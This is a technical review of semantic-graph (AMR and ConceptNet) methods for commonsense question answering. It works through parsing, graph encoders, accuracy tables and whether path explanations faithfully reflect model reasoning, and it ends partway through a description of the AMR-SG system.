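# Semantic graphs as explanations of commonsense question answering

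## Commonsense questions, meaning graphs and faithful explanations

Commonsense question answering means answering questions that require everyday knowledge not stated in the question. A program usually has to choose from a few given answers. Around 2020, several research groups built systems that turn the question into a semantic graph, a network with concepts as nodes and labelled relations as edges, and link that graph to a store of everyday facts. Such a system can show its user a chain of nodes and edges from the question to the chosen answer. Its builders present this chain, called a path explanation, as the reason for the answer. The chains often read well, but whether they describe how the program reached its answer is a separate question and harder to settle.

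### The questions

Much of this work used CommonsenseQA, a set of questions that Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (*CommonsenseQA*, 2018) built from ConceptNet, a large public graph of everyday facts. They took one concept, such as river, and three others that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation, such as waterfall, bridge and valley, which are linked to river by AtLocation. A paid worker then wrote a question for each of the three that had only that concept as its right answer. The question for bridge was "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The worker also added two candidate answers to each question, one picked from ConceptNet and one made up. For the bridge question, these were stream and bottom. Talmor and colleagues counted 12,247 questions, while *I Know What You Asked* (Lim, Oh and colleagues, 2020) used a release with 12,102.

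This way of writing questions affects how well ConceptNet can explain the answers. Four of the five candidates stand in the same ConceptNet relation to the question's main concept. An edge between river and bridge therefore cannot by itself explain why bridge is right, because an equally good edge connects river to waterfall, which is wrong. The workers also never saw the name of the relation, and they often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" started from an AtLocation edge but is about social convention.

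*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a smaller dataset of 5,957 questions with four candidate answers each. It comes with an "open book" of 1,326 elementary science facts, which are usually not enough on their own to answer a question. A typical question is "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?", with the candidates a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, a cotton candy at a store and a Calvin Klein cotton hat. The book includes the fact that metal conducts heat, but the reader has to know that steel is a metal.

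In 2018 both datasets were hard for machines. People answered about 89% of CommonsenseQA correctly, while the best model Talmor and colleagues tried, a version of the language model BERT, scored 56%. On OpenBookQA people scored about 92%. Simple neural baselines, including one that wasn't given the question, scored up to 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model can therefore do much better than chance for reasons unrelated to the question's meaning.

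Current models answer most questions of this kind correctly. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.98 out of 1 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Questions designed to mislead models were still harder in March 2026, when the best of eight models in *BrainBench* (2026) correctly answered 80.3% of 100 brainteasers that people find trivially easy.

### Reading an AMR graph

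The usual format for the semantic graph of a question is Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, which Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, designed for writing down the meanings of whole English sentences. Here is "The boy wants to go":

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-01
            :ARG0 b))
```

Each node has a variable and, after the slash, a concept, so b is a boy and w is an event of wanting. A concept can be a plain English word (boy), a keyword for things like dates and quantities, or a frame such as want-01, which is one sense of a predicate listed in the PropBank lexicon. The lines that begin with a colon are edges, and the label on an edge is a role, the part that one node plays in relation to another. For want-01, ARG0 is the one who wants and ARG1 is what that person wants. The last line has b without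 a concept because the boy who wants is also the one who would go. In a drawing of the graph, his node has two edges coming into it.

The top node, called the root, marks the focus of the sentence. The root of "The boy from the college sang" is sing-01. The root of "the college boy who sang" is boy, and the edge between boy and sing-01 reverses direction and becomes ARG0-of.

Besides the numbered roles, AMR has general ones such as :location, :time, :manner and :purpose, making about 100 relations altogether. A :polarity edge leading to a minus sign marks negation. For questions beginning with words like "what" or "where", annotators put the concept amr-unknown in place of the thing asked for. For example, "What did the girl find?" is a find-01 graph with girl as ARG0 and amr-unknown as ARG1. This is convenient for question answering because the graph marks where the answer belongs.

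The "abstract" in the name means that sentences with the same basic meaning should get the same graph, whatever their grammar. "The boy works hard" and "The boy is a hard worker" share this one:

```
(w / work-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :manner (h / hard))
```

The graph expresses the noun "worker" through the verb frame. Annotators treat many nouns ending in -er or -or this way. For example, an investor is a person who is the ARG0 of invest-01. They have to use judgement, though, because a treasurer is not someone who treasures. Sentences with the same meaning can also still have different graphs. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (Mansouri, 2025) gives the example of "He was absent" and "He was not present".

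### Numbered roles

The role numbers come from PropBank and are easy to misread. In *The Proposition Bank*, Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005) considered a universal list of roles too difficult to define, so they numbered the participants separately for each clearly distinct sense of each verb. *PropBank Comes of Age* (Pradhan, Bonn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the lexicon has since expanded to include nouns, adjectives and multi-word expressions, partly to support AMR, but that each sense still has its own roles.

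Two of the numbers are fairly stable. ARG0 is generally the doer and ARG1 the thing affected. From ARG2 upwards Palmer and colleagues found no consistent meaning across verbs:

| Frame | Sense | What ARG2 stands for |
|---|---|---|
| accept-01 | take willingly | the person one accepts something from |
| kick-01 | drive with the foot | the instrument, by default a foot |
| decline-01 | go down | the amount of the fall |
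| put-01 | change something's location | the destination |
| describe-01 | describe | what the thing is described as |

The sense number matters as much as the role number. The frame decline-01 has no ARG0, since a falling income has no doer, while decline-02, which means "refuse", has only an ARG0 and an ARG1.

The meaning of ARG2 depends on the frame, so readers learn little from a path explanation that passes through an ARG2 edge unless they look up the frame. Similarly, a network that learns a single vector for ARG2 has to use it for instruments, destinations and percentages alike, and can distinguish them only by the neighbouring frame node.

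### What the graph leaves out

Banarescu and colleagues deliberately omitted tense, grammatical number and articles because this made annotation faster and they had no good representation to aim for. Donatelli, Regan and colleagues (2018) later proposed a way to add tense and aspect (the difference between "John eats" and "John is eating") in *Annotation of Tense and Aspect Semantics for Sentential AMR*.

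A deeper omission is that AMR has no universal quantifier. A word like "all" simply modifies the noun, like an adjective. For the CommonsenseQA question "What do all humans want to experience in their own home?", the graph attaches "all" to "humans" but does not represent a claim about each of them. Bos (2019), in *Separating Argument Structure from Logical Structure in AMR*, observes that AMR was not designed for quantifiers or for scope, which is how much of a sentence a word like "every" or "not" applies to, and extends it so that it supports correct inferences with negation. AMR also doesn't mark whether an event is real. In "The boy wants to go", the wanting and the going have the same status, though the boy may never go. Flanigan, O'Gorman and colleagues (2022), in *Meaning Representations for Natural Languages*, describe a successor called Uniform Meaning Representation, which adds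 aspect, scope, number and links between sentences.

The loss of tense probably matters less than it might seem for commonsense questions, since a question about where to find a fox can be answered without it. A much bigger problem, which no refinement of the format could fix, is that an AMR graph represents only what is in a single sentence. Lim and colleagues use the question "Blowfish requires what specific thing to live?", to which the answer is the sea. Its AMR graph has a path from require-01 by :purpose to live-01, and from there by ARG0 to blowfish, where the path stops. A person would go on to reason that a blowfish is a fish, that fish live in water and that seas are water. Even a flawless graph of the question lacks the fact needed to answer it, so Lim and colleagues joined the graph to ConceptNet, where an AtLocation edge leads from blowfish to sea.

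### How good the parsers are

Banarescu and colleagues report that a trained annotator needs seven to ten minutes to write the AMR of a sentence. At that speed, annotating the 12,102 questions of CommonsenseQA would take 1,400 to 2,000 hours, so question-answering systems rely on an AMR parser, which produces the graphs automatically. Parsers make mistakes. Lim and colleagues found most of their graphs sound but said that some could contain wrong concepts or relations.

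Smatch is the standard measure of a parser. It breaks both the parser's graph and a human reference graph into triples, such as (w, instance, want-01) or (w, ARG0, b), and searches for the pairing of variables that makes the most triples match. Precision P is the share of the parser's triples that match, recall R is the share of the reference's triples that match, and the score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). In Mansouri's example, the reference graph represents "The dog chased the ball" and the other graph represents "The canine chased the toy". Each has five triples. The triple for chasing and the two role edges match, but Smatch counts canine for dog and toy for ball as errors, so P and R are both 3/5 and the score is 0.6.

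The best parser in Mansouri's survey, LeakDistill, scores 86.1 and 84.6 out of 100 on the two newest collections of human-made AMR graphs. In 2013, expert annotators scored 83 on news and 79 on web text when their graphs were compared with their own later consensus. But they annotated different sentences under earlier guidelines, so these scores do not show that parsers have overtaken people.

A parser can also score high despite a serious error. The reference graph for "The boy did not go" has four triples: the going, the boy, the ARG0 edge and the :polarity edge. If the parser loses only the negation, its graph has the first three. Precision is then 1, recall is 0.75 and Smatch is about 0.86, as good as the best parser's average, even though the graph means the opposite of the sentence. An explanation that runs through such a graph starts from a misreading, and the path itself would not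 show this.

### From graphs to an answer

ConceptNet is simpler than AMR. It consists of triples, each joining two concepts by a relation, such as (gambler, CapableOf, lose money). Talmor and colleagues put the number of triples at 32 million. Each ConceptNet edge is a general statement about the world, whereas an AMR edge represents part of the meaning of one sentence. The nodes of the two graphs do not always correspond exactly either. Lim and colleagues point out that AMR's frame play-11 means performing music, while ConceptNet's node "play" also covers games and betting, so matching the two by spelling can bring in facts about the wrong sense.

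A neural network computes with numbers, so the system must convert both the words and the graph into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The text encoder, a language model, reads the question together with one candidate answer and produces the text embedding. The graph encoder starts with a vector for each node, updates each vector by mixing in those of other nodes, and then pools them into a single vector, the graph embedding. In Lim and colleagues' design, the system puts the two embeddings side by side, and a final layer uses them to choose among the candidates.

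Attention weights control how much each node contributes to an update. To update the node blowfish, for example, the encoder computes a relevance score for each node, then rescales the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If live-01 gets 0.6, sea 0.3 and require-01 0.1, the update draws mostly on live-01, half as much on sea, and only a little on require-01. Lim and colleagues take the paths with high weights to be the reasoning behind the answer.

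The design alone gives reason to doubt that step. The attention weights show how nodes mix inside the graph encoder, but not how far the final layer relies on the graph embedding. The final layer also receives the text embedding, and the text encoder may well have learned during training that blowfish and sea go together. Even if the final layer did not use the graph embedding at all, the system would still produce a full set of attention weights, and one could still draw a path from them.

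### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the plausibility of an explanation from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other.

The steel spoon question shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Suppose a model has learned only to choose the candidate with the most letters. It picks "a steel spoon in a cafeteria", which is the longest of the four and also the correct answer. If the system then displays the path "spoon, made of steel, a kind of metal, conducts heat", the explanation is plausible but wholly unfaithful, because no part of it played a role in the choice.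 If the system instead displays "this candidate has the most letters", the explanation is faithful because it describes exactly what the model did. Few users would trust it, though, because the number of letters is an absurd reason for a claim about heat.

The implausible message is more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, because it shows that the model will probably get the next question wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a case with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

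Several common ways of evaluating an explanation do not show that it is faithful. Asking people whether a path makes sense measures only plausibility, because nobody can see by inspection whether the path matches the model's computation, and a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Comparing the path with correct human reasoning has the same problem, and it leaves out the cases where the model is wrong, which an explanation should also cover. Even an unfaithful explanation can help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides.

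They also treat the claim that a model is interpretable by design, which could be made of many graph-based systems, as one to verify like any other. They give the example of attention, which was considered interpretable by design until several studies in 2019 questioned this. Verifying the claim means interfering with the model, for example by giving it another question's graph and seeing whether its answer changes.

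Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend measuring how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, and warn against expecting a yes-or-no answer. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a determined critic will nearly always find some input where it differs from what the model did. A path through a graph might be a fair account of a model's choice on questions about where things are, but a poor one on questions about why people clap.

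## Joining the question's AMR graph to ConceptNet

Lim and colleagues wanted their system to answer CommonsenseQA questions more accurately than a language model alone, and to show people how it got from the question to the answer. They thought language models scored well but could not explain their reasoning. Other groups had already added facts from ConceptNet. Lim and Lim (2020), in *The method of Graph Integration using AMR graph and ConceptNet Graph*, object that such systems explain an answer only through the question's separate words and fetch facts that the question does not need. In both papers, the system first parses the question, then uses its AMR graph to choose the facts. Lim and Lim describe this for OpenBookQA in three pages and report no scores, so the early evidence comes from the CommonsenseQA system.

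### Choosing the facts

One of the questions is "What home entertainment equipment requires cable?", with the candidate answers radio shack, substation, cabinet, television and desk. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 parser turns the question into an AMR graph with require-01 at the root, equipment as its ARG0 and cable as its ARG1. Edges labelled mod, for modifier, connect equipment to entertainment and home. The system then looks up these concepts in ConceptNet and finds, for instance, that a home is used for living, that cable television is a synonym of cable, and that cable is also a term in telegraphy.

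Lim and colleagues prune the graph because attaching every ConceptNet fact would add irrelevant branches. They keep a fact only if it belongs to a concept in an ARG0 or ARG1 position, and they never attach facts to a frame. This removes living, house and game, which belong to concepts in other positions, and need, which came from the frame require-01. Equipment and cable are in ARG0 or ARG1 positions, so the ConceptNet nodes cable television, telegraphy and material remain. The final graph is the whole AMR graph plus these nodes and their edges.

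The ban on frames prevents mix-ups like the one between play-11 and ConceptNet's broader "play". Lim and colleagues also argue that a frame is the central point of the graph, where extra facts would distract from the useful paths. But the ban can also exclude the concept a question is about. In "What do audiences clap for?", clapping is the frame and audiences are its ARG0, so the system can look up audiences but not clapping.

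Lim and colleagues chose ARG0 and ARG1 because these roles are the most common. In their 8,500 training questions, the parser produced 76,203 edges: 32% were ARG1, 23% ARG0 and 8% ARG2. But a common role isn't necessarily informative. In the question about standing on a river to see water falling, the river is a place, and AMR would normally give it a different role. The system would then fetch nothing about rivers, even though the question's writer started from the concept "river". Lim and colleagues acknowledge that other roles might work better.

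### Scoring pairs of concepts

The graph encoder adapts Cai and Lam's (2019) graph transformer. Each concept starts with a vector from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors, plus a vector for its position. For every pair of concepts i and j, the system finds the shortest path between them in the graph. A recurrent network processes this path one item at a time, forwards and backwards, keeping a running summary in each direction. Another layer converts the two summaries into the vectors r_ij, for the path from i to j, and r_ji, for the path from j to i.

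The attention score of the pair combines these path vectors with the concept vectors c_i and c_j:

```
s_ij = (c_i + r_ij) W (c_j + r_ji)
     = c_i W c_j + c_i W r_ji + r_ij W c_j + r_ij W r_ji
```

W is the product of two matrices of learned weights. Single numbers in place of the vectors make the four terms easier to follow. Let c_i be 1, c_j be 2, r_ij be 0.5, r_ji be −1 and W be 1:

| Term | What it depends on | Value |
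|---|---|---|
| c_i W c_j | the two concepts, without the path | 2 |
| c_i W r_ji | concept i and the path back from j | −1 |
| r_ij W c_j | the path from i and concept j | 1 |
| r_ij W r_ji | the path in both directions, without the concepts | −0.5 |

The score is 2 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. An ordinary transformer uses only the first term and would score this pair at 2, so the path lowers the score by 0.5.

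The pair can still get a high attention weight. Suppose concept i can attend to only one concept besides j, and that concept has a score of 0.5. To turn the scores into weights, we divide e^1.5 and e^0.5 by their sum, which gives j a weight of 0.73 and the other concept 0.27, even though the path lowered j's score. Highlighting the path from i to j because of the 0.73 weight would credit the path with an effect that came from the two concepts. The path's contribution can be seen only by looking at the four terms separately, but the published explanations show only the final weights.

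Once the concepts have exchanged information, the encoder adds up their vectors and passes the result through more transformer layers to produce the graph embedding. The final softmax layer receives this embedding together with the text embedding and turns the scores of the five candidates into probabilities.

### The paths shown as reasons

The blowfish path runs from require-01 through live-01 and blowfish to sea. Lim and colleagues read it as "Blowfish needs the sea to live." They use the path to introduce the method and report no attention weights for it.

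They do report weights for the cable question, from a system with BERT as its text encoder. Four paths have the highest:

| From | By way of | To |
|---|---|---|
| cable | a Synonym edge | cable television |
| cable television | cable, require-01, equipment | entertainment |
| entertainment | equipment, require-01, cable | telegraphy |
| telegraphy | a HasContext edge | cable |

Lim and colleagues conclude that their graph encoder can perform commonsense reasoning by exploring such paths. The paths do connect entertainment equipment with cable television, and a reader who knows that the answer is television will probably find them sensible.

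That reader still has to fill in much of the explanation. None of the paths ends at television, which is not in the graph. The closest node, cable television, is included as a synonym of cable, so it represents what is required rather than the equipment that requires it. Two of the four paths start or end at telegraphy, which does not help explain why one would choose a television over a desk.

The blowfish path also has problems. The candidates are sea water, hatred, fish market, body of water and jungle, and the paper's drawing of the ConceptNet facts about blowfish includes fish market as well as sea, so a very similar path leads to a wrong answer. Lim and colleagues list this among the typical failures of their system. When a wrong candidate with the same relation is in the graph, the encoder may use the path to that candidate. The encoder also probably would not use the blowfish path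 as printed. The blowfish both requires and lives, so require-01 has its own ARG0 edge to blowfish, and the shortest path from require-01 to sea skips live-01. The printed path is more convincing because it includes living, but the encoder would use the shorter one for that pair of concepts.

The encoder computes a weight for every pair of concepts, including pairs that no edge joins, but it never selects a path. The pruned cable graph has nine concepts and so 36 pairs, each with a weight in both directions. Each of the encoder's several attention heads computes a separate set of these weights. A person then picks out the large weights and draws the paths between those concepts. Lim and colleagues do not say how they combined the heads' weights into one number per pair.

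They also did not test whether the paths are faithful. Their experiments measure accuracy, and readers can judge the two examples only for plausibility. A simple test would be to delete the edge between "cable" and "cable television" and see whether the system still answers "television". It might well, because the text encoder also receives both words directly.

### Whether the graph can change the answer

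The answer candidates enter the system through the text encoder. The published definition of the graph covers only the question's AMR graph and the ConceptNet neighbours of its ARG0 and ARG1 concepts, and none of the five candidates for the cable question is in the graph. The remark that wrong candidates are sometimes in the graph is also consistent with the graph not being built around the candidates, since it would otherwise always contain them.

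If the code follows this description, all five candidates of a question share one graph embedding. This has a surprising consequence when the final layer is linear, which is the simplest reading of "softmax layer". A linear layer multiplies each number in the two embeddings by a learned weight and adds up the results. With t_k for the text embedding of candidate k, g for the graph embedding, and w_t and w_g for the weights, the score and probability of the candidate are:

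```
score_k = w_t · t_k + w_g · g
p_k     = e^(score_k) / (e^(score_1) + ... + e^(score_5))
```

The term w_g · g is the same for every candidate, so it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor and cancels. The graph's content therefore has no effect on which candidate the system chooses. For example, if two candidates have text scores of 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If the graph adds 5 to both, the scores become 8 and 6, but the probabilities stay the same.

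Training would not fix this, because it adjusts each weight according to how much that weight affects the error, and anything that cancels has no effect on the error. The graph encoder would essentially keep its initial random weights. Its attention weights would reflect those initial weights and the GloVe vectors, and nothing it had learned about answering questions.

The graph can matter if there is a nonlinear step between the embeddings and the scores, because the network can then respond to combinations, such as a graph that contains "sea" together with a candidate about water. Lim and colleagues describe no such step, but their code may have one, and some of the results below suggest that the graph did have an effect. Even then, the network would connect the end of the path to the chosen candidate in its final layers, and the graph encoder's attention weights do not show that connection.

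### The dispute over attention

Even if the graph embedding affects the answer, the concepts with large attention weights might not be the ones that influence it. Researchers argued about this in 2019, mostly for recurrent networks that read text, and neither of the two best-known papers tested graph encoders.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changes the prediction. The agreement was often weak. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost the same, which they frequently found. They argued that if a model would give the same answer while attending to quite different words, one can't say it gave that answer because of the words it attended to.

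Attention mixes vectors that earlier layers may already have made alike. If two concepts have the values 3.0 and 3.1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a mixture of 3.01, and reversing the weights produces 3.09. A picture of the weights would look completely different, but the rest of the network would receive nearly the same number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input, after training, whereas a model has to produce its weights from what it has learned. They argued that a fairer test would be to train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention. They trained such models and used the resulting weights to guide a simpler network, but these weights helped it less than the original ones did. They also questioned whether an explanation must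 be unique, since one prediction may have several reasonable explanations.

The disagreement between the two papers is therefore partly about what counts as an explanation. Attention weights in some models can give one reasonable account of a prediction, but identifying the facts the answer depended on requires more, because a second set of weights with the same result shows that the first was not necessary.

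As a preliminary check, Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed setting all the attention weights equal, retraining the model and comparing the accuracy. This made little difference on some of the datasets they examined, so attention could not explain much there. Lim and colleagues do not report a comparison with a graph encoder whose attention weights are equal, so it is unclear whether the pattern of attention in their system matters, even if the graph does.

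### What the graph adds to accuracy

Accuracy can't show that a path is faithful, but it can indicate whether the graph has any effect. Getting a score on the official test set took two weeks, so Lim and colleagues set aside 1,241 of the official training questions for their own tests. With BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, as the text encoder, they obtained these results:

| Input | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers, about |
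|---|---|---|
| Text only | 51.59 | 640 |
| Text and pruned ConceptNet | 52.53 | 652 |
| Text and AMR | 52.78 | 655 |
| Text, AMR and full ConceptNet | 52.94 | 657 |
| Text and full ConceptNet | 53.10 | 659 |
| Text, AMR and pruned ConceptNet | 53.58 | 665 |

The combination of AMR and pruned ConceptNet scores highest, but it gets only about six more questions right than full ConceptNet without AMR. Two separately trained models will differ on many questions by chance. By the usual statistical standard, a lead of six would be convincing only if there were fewer than ten questions that only one of the models got right. The lead over text alone is about 25 questions, which would be convincing only if there were fewer than roughly 160 such questions. Two models that are each wrong nearly half the time could easily differ on more than that.

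Pruning also has an inconsistent effect, raising the score from 52.94 to 53.58 when the AMR graph is present but lowering it from 53.10 to 52.53 when the AMR graph is absent. Lim and colleagues attribute the success of their pruned graph to the removal of unnecessary paths, but this does not explain why pruning lowered the score for ConceptNet alone. The comparison also doesn't quite isolate the effect of the AMR graph, because the version without it keeps the facts about "require". The combined graph leaves these out because require-01 is a frame.

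The results with other text encoders are better evidence for the graph. Lim and colleagues tried six, and the combined graph raised the accuracy of all of them, from 0.72 points with ELECTRA-base to 3.30 points with XLNet-base. Six gains out of six would be unusual if the graph embedding cancelled, which is a reason to suspect that the system has a step the paper omits. However, choosing the best of several training runs could produce the same pattern.

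The choice of text encoder made a much larger difference. Replacing BERT-base with ELECTRA-base, without any graph, raised accuracy from 51.59% to 70.19%. Adding the graph to ELECTRA-base then produced about nine more correct answers. On the official test set of 1,140 questions, ELECTRA-large with the graph scored 75.43%, and an earlier system that joined XLNet to ConceptNet scored 75.30%, a difference of one or two questions. Lim and colleagues give no official score for ELECTRA-large alone, so the graph's contribution to the 75.43% is unknown.

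A text encoder may already capture who does what to whom in a sentence, in which case the sentence's AMR graph adds little. *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on much larger models.

### The parse that lost the illness

The system also depends on its parser. Lim and colleagues report what the parser made of the question "What can help you with an illness?":

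```
(vv1 / possible
   :ARG1 (vv2 / help-01
            :ARG0 (vv3 / amr-unknown)))
```

The graph has lost both the illness and "you". It now means "What can help?", which could equally be a question about a flat tyre. Lim and colleagues comment that the system may lack the information it needs to extract facts from ConceptNet. Under their pruning rules, it probably cannot attach any facts. Only help-01 and amr-unknown are in ARG0 or ARG1 positions. The rules exclude help-01 because it is a frame, and ConceptNet has nothing to add to amr-unknown because it is a placeholder for the answer.

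The text encoder still receives the word "illness", so the system might answer correctly anyway. It would also still compute attention weights for the three remaining concepts, and one could draw a path from those weights. That path could not be the reason for a correct answer about illness, since nothing in it concerns illness. Lim and colleagues do not say how common such errors are, and they did not correct any parses to see how many answers would change.

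### Other roles, and an attack on the questions

Two years later, Oh, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Representation Using Sub-Symbolic Knowledge in Commonsense Reasoning*, developed the system further. They tried attaching ConceptNet facts to concepts in other roles, again with BERT-base and the same 1,241 questions:

| Where ConceptNet facts attach | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Only concepts outside the numbered roles | 50.77 |
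| No graph, text only | 51.59 |
| All concepts in the AMR graph | 52.38 |
| Only concepts in ARG0 and ARG1 positions | 52.54 |
| Full ConceptNet, no AMR graph | 53.10 |
| Concepts in any numbered role | 53.51 |

Adding facts about concepts in roles such as time and manner did not help, and the system scored slightly below BERT alone. Extending the rule from ARG0 and ARG1 to all numbered roles let the system answer about 12 more questions correctly. Its total was still only about five higher than with ConceptNet and no AMR.

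The gain from the additional roles is also uncertain because Oh and colleagues report two scores for what appears to be the same ARG0 and ARG1 model, 52.54 in one table and 53.58, the 2020 figure, in another. Retraining might explain the difference, which is about 13 questions and larger than the gain from adding the other numbered roles. The extended rule scores very slightly below 53.58. On a separate set of 1,221 development questions, it is ahead by five or six questions, depending on which figure is used for the ARG0 and ARG1 model.

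The gains on OpenBookQA are larger. With facts attached to all the numbered roles, Oh and colleagues raised BERT-base from 47.2% to 56.0% and ELECTRA-large from 77.6% to 82.4%, or 44 and 24 more correct answers on the 500 test questions. ELECTRA-base answered only five more correctly. A gain of 44 questions is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, although BERT's accuracy can vary a lot between training runs on a dataset this small. The gain suggests that the added graph encoder helped, but the reported results include no run with a scrambled graph, which would show whether the system benefited from the right facts or just from a larger network.

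Oh and colleagues also attacked the questions, to find out how well language models understand them. They call the altered set SRL-C, after semantic role labelling, the task of marking who does what to whom in a sentence. Accuracy on the development questions changed as follows:

| Model | Original questions (%) | Under attack (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 51.81 | 46.03 | 5.78 |
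| BERT-base with AMR and ConceptNet | 54.38 | 53.32 | 1.06 |

BERT lost about 71 correct answers and the graph model lost about 13. Oh and colleagues conclude that question-answering models need the logical structure of AMR. The result is also evidence that the graph embedding does not cancel in this version of the system. If it did, the graph model would just be BERT trained a second time, and it would probably lose about as many answers as BERT did.

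Whether the smaller loss shows understanding depends on what the attack changed. If it reworded the questions but kept their meaning, a model should give the same answers as before, and the graph model did better. If it altered the roles, for instance by swapping the chaser and the chased, the right answer may have changed too, in which case keeping the old answer would be a fault. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) call this undersensitivity. They found it in models that answer questions about a text, by searching for changed questions to which a model gave the same answer with even more confidence.

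It also matters which version of the question the parser received. If it parsed the original wording while the text encoder read the altered wording, the graph model had an intact copy of the question that BERT lacked. Its smaller loss would then be weak evidence that AMR helped, because a second copy of the original sentence might have protected it equally well. Parsing the altered question would make the comparison fairer, since the change would then affect both the graph and the text encoder.

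## Using AMR graphs to choose the facts a model reads

A semantic graph can also be used to choose which sentences a language model reads. *Dynamic Semantic Graph Construction and Reasoning for Explainable Multi-hop Science Question Answering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents AMR-SG, a system that does this for OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. ARC-Challenge contains the ARC science questions that both a simple search program and a word-association program got wrong. AMR-SG finds its paths with an ordinary graph search, rather than drawing them from attention weights as Lim and colleagues did, so one can check exactly why it found a given path.

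### From a question to a set of facts

One OpenBookQA question begins "A seismograph can accurately describe", and the candidates are how rough the footing will be, how bad the weather will be, how stable the ground will be and how shaky the horse will be. AMR-SG goes through the following steps for each candidate separately:

1. Hand-written rules join the question and the candidate into a statement, such as "A seismograph can accurately describe how stable the ground will be."
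2. A search engine retrieves 100 facts that share words with the statement. For OpenBookQA, 10 come from the open book and 90 from the ARC Corpus, a collection of about 14 million science sentences.
3. An AMR parser turns the statement and all the facts into graphs.
4. The system merges the graphs wherever they contain the same concept.
5. It deletes the edges that directly join the question's concepts to the candidate's concepts within the statement.
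6. It searches for all paths that lead from a question concept to a candidate concept through the facts, and keeps up to 15 facts that lie on such paths (20 for ARC-Challenge).
7. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, reads the statement with these facts, and the system scores the candidate.

The deletion in step 5 is necessary because every statement, true or false, connects its question to its candidate. The statement about the horse links seismograph to horse, just as the correct one links seismograph to ground. The system compares the four statements to tell question concepts from candidate concepts. A concept that occurs in all four, like seismograph, belongs to the question, and the others belong to the candidate.

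For the seismograph question, the top results of the search engine included nothing useful. The two facts that help are "A seismograph is a kind of tool for measuring the size of an earthquake" and "An earthquake is a shockwave travelling through the ground." Neither the question nor the answer mentions earthquakes, so both facts ranked low among the 100. The merged graph brings them back, because they share the concept earthquake and together connect the question to the answer:

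```
seismograph → tool → measure-01 → size-01 → earthquake → ground
```

Xu and colleagues probably shortened this path for display, since an AMR graph of the second fact would normally have shockwave and travel-01 between earthquake and ground. The path is still sensible, but it ends at ground and never reaches stable, so it would support "how fertile the ground will be" just as well. The reader has to add that earthquakes make the ground unstable.

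### What counts as a connection

AMR-SG ignores edge labels and directions when it merges graphs. Xu and colleagues reason that this information describes relations inside one sentence and does not help connect different sentences. The paths therefore do not include PropBank roles, so "Owls eat mice" and "Mice eat owls" would connect owls to mice in the same way.

AMR contributes a standard set of concepts. A fact with "measuring" and a fact with "measured" can be linked through the concept measure-01, while facts that use different senses of a verb stay separate if the parser has recognised the senses correctly. Wein and Opitz (2024), in *A Survey of AMR Applications*, describe merging graphs at matching concepts as a general technique, which other researchers have used to summarise texts. But a program could also link sentences that share a content word, without any parsing. Xu and colleagues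 don't compare AMR-SG with such a program, so it is unclear how much of AMR-SG's success depends on AMR.

Such connections form easily. Suppose the 100 facts for the weather candidate included the seismograph fact and the sentence "A barometer is a tool for predicting the weather." The two graphs would merge at tool, creating a path from seismograph through tool to weather. AMR-SG would then pass both facts to RoBERTa as support for a wrong answer, and RoBERTa would have to distinguish the seismograph from the barometer.

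In *Learning to Explain*, Jhamtani and Clark (2020) measured how often connected facts support an answer. Each of their chains is two sentences that share words with each other and with the question or answer, so the result is about shared words, not AMR graphs. Paid workers judged 998 chains for the correct answers to OpenBookQA questions and accepted only 9.5% as valid reasoning. For a similar question, which asks what eats krill and plankton and has the answer "sponges", one chain joins "Whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals" to "Sponges contain microscopic animals." The sentences share the word "animals", but containing animals is different from eating them. A valid chain for the same answer says that filter feeders eat krill and plankton and that sponges are filter feeders.

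The 9.5% figure doesn't apply directly to AMR-SG, which searches a larger set of facts and allows longer paths. But AMR-SG couldn't reject the whale chain either, because the frames and their roles distinguish eating from containing, and its search accepts any frame and any role between concepts.

Some of the published paths have similar flaws. For a question about which cell can perform photosynthesis, the path runs from photosynthesis through plant to cabbage. The answer, a cabbage cell, is correct, but the second fact on the path is about skunk cabbage, a wetland plant that is not a cabbage.

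### How the system combines the facts

RoBERTa reads the statement and the selected facts as one text and produces a vector for each word, plus one that summarises the whole text. A small graph network then combines the word vectors in each sentence into a single vector by taking the largest value in each position, and links two sentences if they share a concept in the merged graph.

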